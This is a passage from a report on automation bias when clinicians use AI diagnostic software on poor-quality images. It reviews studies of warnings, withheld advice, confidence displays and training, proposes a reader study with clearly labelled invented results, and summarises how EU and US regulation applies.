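The physicians who made this judgment accepted 87% of the lists that contained the right diagnosis, but also 64% of those that did not. The question gave them no new information about the AI. Sakamoto and colleagues contrast this with a drone simulation in which the system warned people who were trusting the AI too much, and their performance improved. The Sakamoto study was small and used written histories, so it is weak evidence about warnings on images.

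Clinicians may also start to ignore a warning that appears often. In the example of 1,000 images, a warning on every poor image would appear 200 times, and the software's advice would be right on 140 of those images. A clinician who saw that the advice was usually right might ignore the warning even on the 60 images where the advice was wrong.

### Withholding uncertain advice

Software can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician. Developers often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

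The clinicians reviewed the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of patients with acute respiratory failure, then decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw a score for every disease. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

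The figures below cover only the diseases for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong advice | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong advice removed the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Every clinician read the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain part of the difference.

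Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI score for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message did not mean this, but they may not have remembered it in every case. The remaining scores may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. If the emergency doctor's software hid its pneumonia score because of the blur but still showed "heart failure likely", she might treat the heart failure and forget the antibiotics. A message that movement had made the lung bases unreadable might prevent this mistake, but the experiment did not test such messages or vary image quality.

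Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

A real system would also be worse at choosing which advice to hide. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to identify the incorrect predictions to hide, and added a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Real software has to use something like its own uncertainty. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) describes a system that mostly withheld its answer on brain scan slices with low contrast, few diagnostic signs or ambiguous anatomy.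 *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes hiding advice below a confidence threshold, partly so that clinicians have fewer suggestions to check. Both papers study algorithms and do not show how clinicians would respond.

This approach fails if the software's confidence stays high on a poor image, as it did for many of the models Liu and colleagues tested. A quality gate could still catch such an image because it does not depend on that confidence.

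Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI. Some participants received advice on every decision, and others only on a random subset. All the advice was appropriate, so any difference came from the withholding. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes withheld it, while people who did not tended to accept less.

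Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result for self-rated experts to the effort these experts put into comparing each recommendation with their own judgment. If clinicians respond the same way, then once the software stops giving advice on poor images, a radiologist might follow more of its advice on clear ones, and a less confident nurse might follow less. A hospital that tests this should therefore also measure how much clinicians rely on the advice for clear images.

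### Displayed confidence

Showing the AI's confidence lets clinicians see its advice and decide how much weight to give it. However, Spain's students misinterpreted the displayed confidence, and the displays that Ingram and colleagues tested did not reliably change trust.

In Rao's study, CT technologists reported lower mental demand and time pressure when they used software that showed its confidence. The software recorded each decision to accept or override a recommendation. A hospital could compare such a log with later expert reviews to check whether staff were overriding the recommendations that were wrong.

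A hospital should check the software's confidence figures separately for poor images before showing those figures to doctors. Suppose the software shows 80% confidence on 1,000 images and is right on 800 of them. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, even if it was right on 740 of 900 clear images and only 60 of 100 poor ones. Displaying 60% on the poor images would give a doctor who is right 70% of the time a reason to keep her own reading. The main difficulty is collecting enough poor images with confirmed diagnoses. With only 100, the margin of error around that 60% is about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

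### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the advice

A clinician who records her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot base it on the AI's advice, and the hospital gets a record of when that advice changed her mind. This first step takes extra time on every image, and Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that answering first made people more accurate.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may lead clinicians to defend a wrong first answer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and answered before seeing the AI's advice. They disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases. Among the decisions they changed, 9% went from correct to incorrect even though the AI was correct. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it cannot establish whether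 answering first caused either result.

A clinician who must give a diagnosis from a poor image may have to guess. She might then treat the AI's finding as a challenge to that guess, as if it were a considered judgment. The form could let her write "cannot assess the right lung base" instead, which would record what she could see without committing her to a diagnosis. Researchers would need to test whether this improves her final decision.

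The initial reading form should also record how the clinician plans to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees in breast imaging. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainees still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the management to match the AI's error in 19.4% of cases. An initial reading that records only the diagnosis may therefore not stop an AI error from affecting the patient's care.

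### Training on the AI's failures

Clinicians may not learn an AI's weaknesses just by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and think participants probably assumed it was free of errors. Training could correct that assumption by showing clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, with the correct diagnoses.

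Training that shows clinicians only the software's mistakes could make them rely on it too little. In Madhavan and colleagues' experiments, an aid's errors on easy targets seemed to have this effect. Training cases should therefore include correct and incorrect advice on both clear and poor images, in roughly the proportions that the software produces. Clinicians would also need to see the correct answer soon after each case.

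The emergency doctor might learn from such a course that this software often mistakes movement blur for pneumonia but still detects misplaced tubes. Staff would have to make time for the course, and the hospital would have to update the cases when the software changed. Even if she knew that half of the pneumonia alarms on blurred films were false, she could not tell which ones from the film alone.

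### A study to run before deployment

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for a study of fracture-detection software, comes close to what is needed. Clinicians of varying experience read a large set of X-rays with and without AI. The researchers plan to examine whether image quality affects accuracy and whether clinicians make more mistakes when the AI is wrong.

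Hospitals also need to know whether poor images make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. An ordinary set of X-rays may contain too few poor images that the AI misreads to test this. If 10% of 500 X-rays are poor and the AI is wrong on 20% of those, there are only ten such cases. Researchers can get enough of them by controlling image quality and the AI's advice separately.

They could start with 240 chest X-rays whose diagnoses they have confirmed by other means, such as CT, and make a blurred version of each. Forty clinicians would then each see every patient once, in one version, and decide whether the patient had pneumonia:

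- 100 clear X-rays with advice, which is wrong on 20 of them
- 100 blurred X-rays with advice, which is also wrong on 20
- 20 clear and 20 blurred X-rays without advice

The researchers would rotate the X-rays so that each appeared in every condition for some clinicians, with the same advice on its clear and blurred versions. The advice would be wrong on a fifth of cases, which is less artificial than the half that Ingram and colleagues used, and 40 clinicians would still give 800 answers for each combination of image quality and wrong advice.

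The report should give compliance in all four combinations, as in these invented results.

| Images | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Compliance difference | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 18% | 76 points | 90% |
| Blurred | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 70% |

The compliance difference falls by 41 points, mostly because clinicians have more difficulty reading the blurred X-rays themselves. Their accuracy without AI would by itself produce differences of 80 points on clear X-rays and 40 on blurred ones. On blurred X-rays, correct advice made clinicians 15 points more likely to give the right answer (85% instead of 70%), and incorrect advice made them 20 points more likely to give the wrong one (50% instead of 30%).

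These figures can also show how accurate the AI has to be to help. If it is right on a proportion *a* of blurred X-rays, the clinicians' accuracy with advice is:

0.85*a* + 0.50(1 − *a*)

Clinicians' calculated accuracy with the software exceeds their unaided 70% when the software's own accuracy, *a*, is above about 57%. The hospital can test the real software on blurred X-rays and compare its accuracy with 57%. The calculation assumes that clinicians would follow the advice at the same rates if the software were more or less accurate than in the study. A second test, using the software's real output on naturally poor images, would check this assumption. It would also include images on which the clinicians and the software tend to make the same mistakes.

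Researchers should report missed disease and false alarms separately, because Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding advice affected them differently. They should also ask clinicians for the treatment decision, because the breast imaging trainees could choose the wrong management even when they got the category right. Clinicians should be able to request a repeat X-ray, but they should still give their best answer from the one they have, so that the hardest cases stay in the results.

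The same study could compare safeguards by randomly assigning clinicians either to see a warning on blurred X-rays or to receive no AI advice on them. The researchers could then measure how each safeguard changed clinicians' decisions, which they cannot learn by counting the AI's errors.

### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Most diagnostic imaging software falls into this category. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data the system needs. A manufacturer that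 knows movement blur makes its software less accurate would have to say so in the instructions.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system, including hospitals, to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control those data. A hospital controls which X-ray machine it buys and how it trains its staff, but it has much less control over whether a breathless patient moves.

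These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

The Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems and manage their risks, but it does not specifically require them to test how clinicians rely on the AI when images are poor. A manufacturer could tell clinicians about automation bias without measuring whether they accept more wrong advice on blurred images.

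### United States rules

In the US, software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption from device regulation that covers some other clinical decision support. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026 and removed a discussion of automation bias. The change therefore makes little direct difference to imaging software.

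The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the software's known limitations, the compatible imaging equipment and the acceptable ways of taking the images. They should also describe any quality checks on the input and explain how these suit the intended patients and setting. If a manufacturer excludes some images from its tests, it should justify this as consistent with how the finished product processes images. A manufacturer that tested only sharp X-rays would therefore have difficulty justifying this if its product also accepted blurred ones.

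The FDA notes that the main test for software that helps clinicians interpret images is usually a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the AI. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA also recommends testing how well the model performs when its input changes in foreseeable ways. A manufacturer could run these tests separately, with clinicians reading mostly good images and the software alone analysing poor ones. Neither test would show how clinicians respond to wrong advice on a poor image.

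The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA had placed it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Its recommendations are not binding, so it does not require manufacturers to test how clinicians rely on AI when images are poor. However, the FDA can ask a manufacturer for more information when reviewing a device, and could use that power to request results for all four combinations of image quality and advice.
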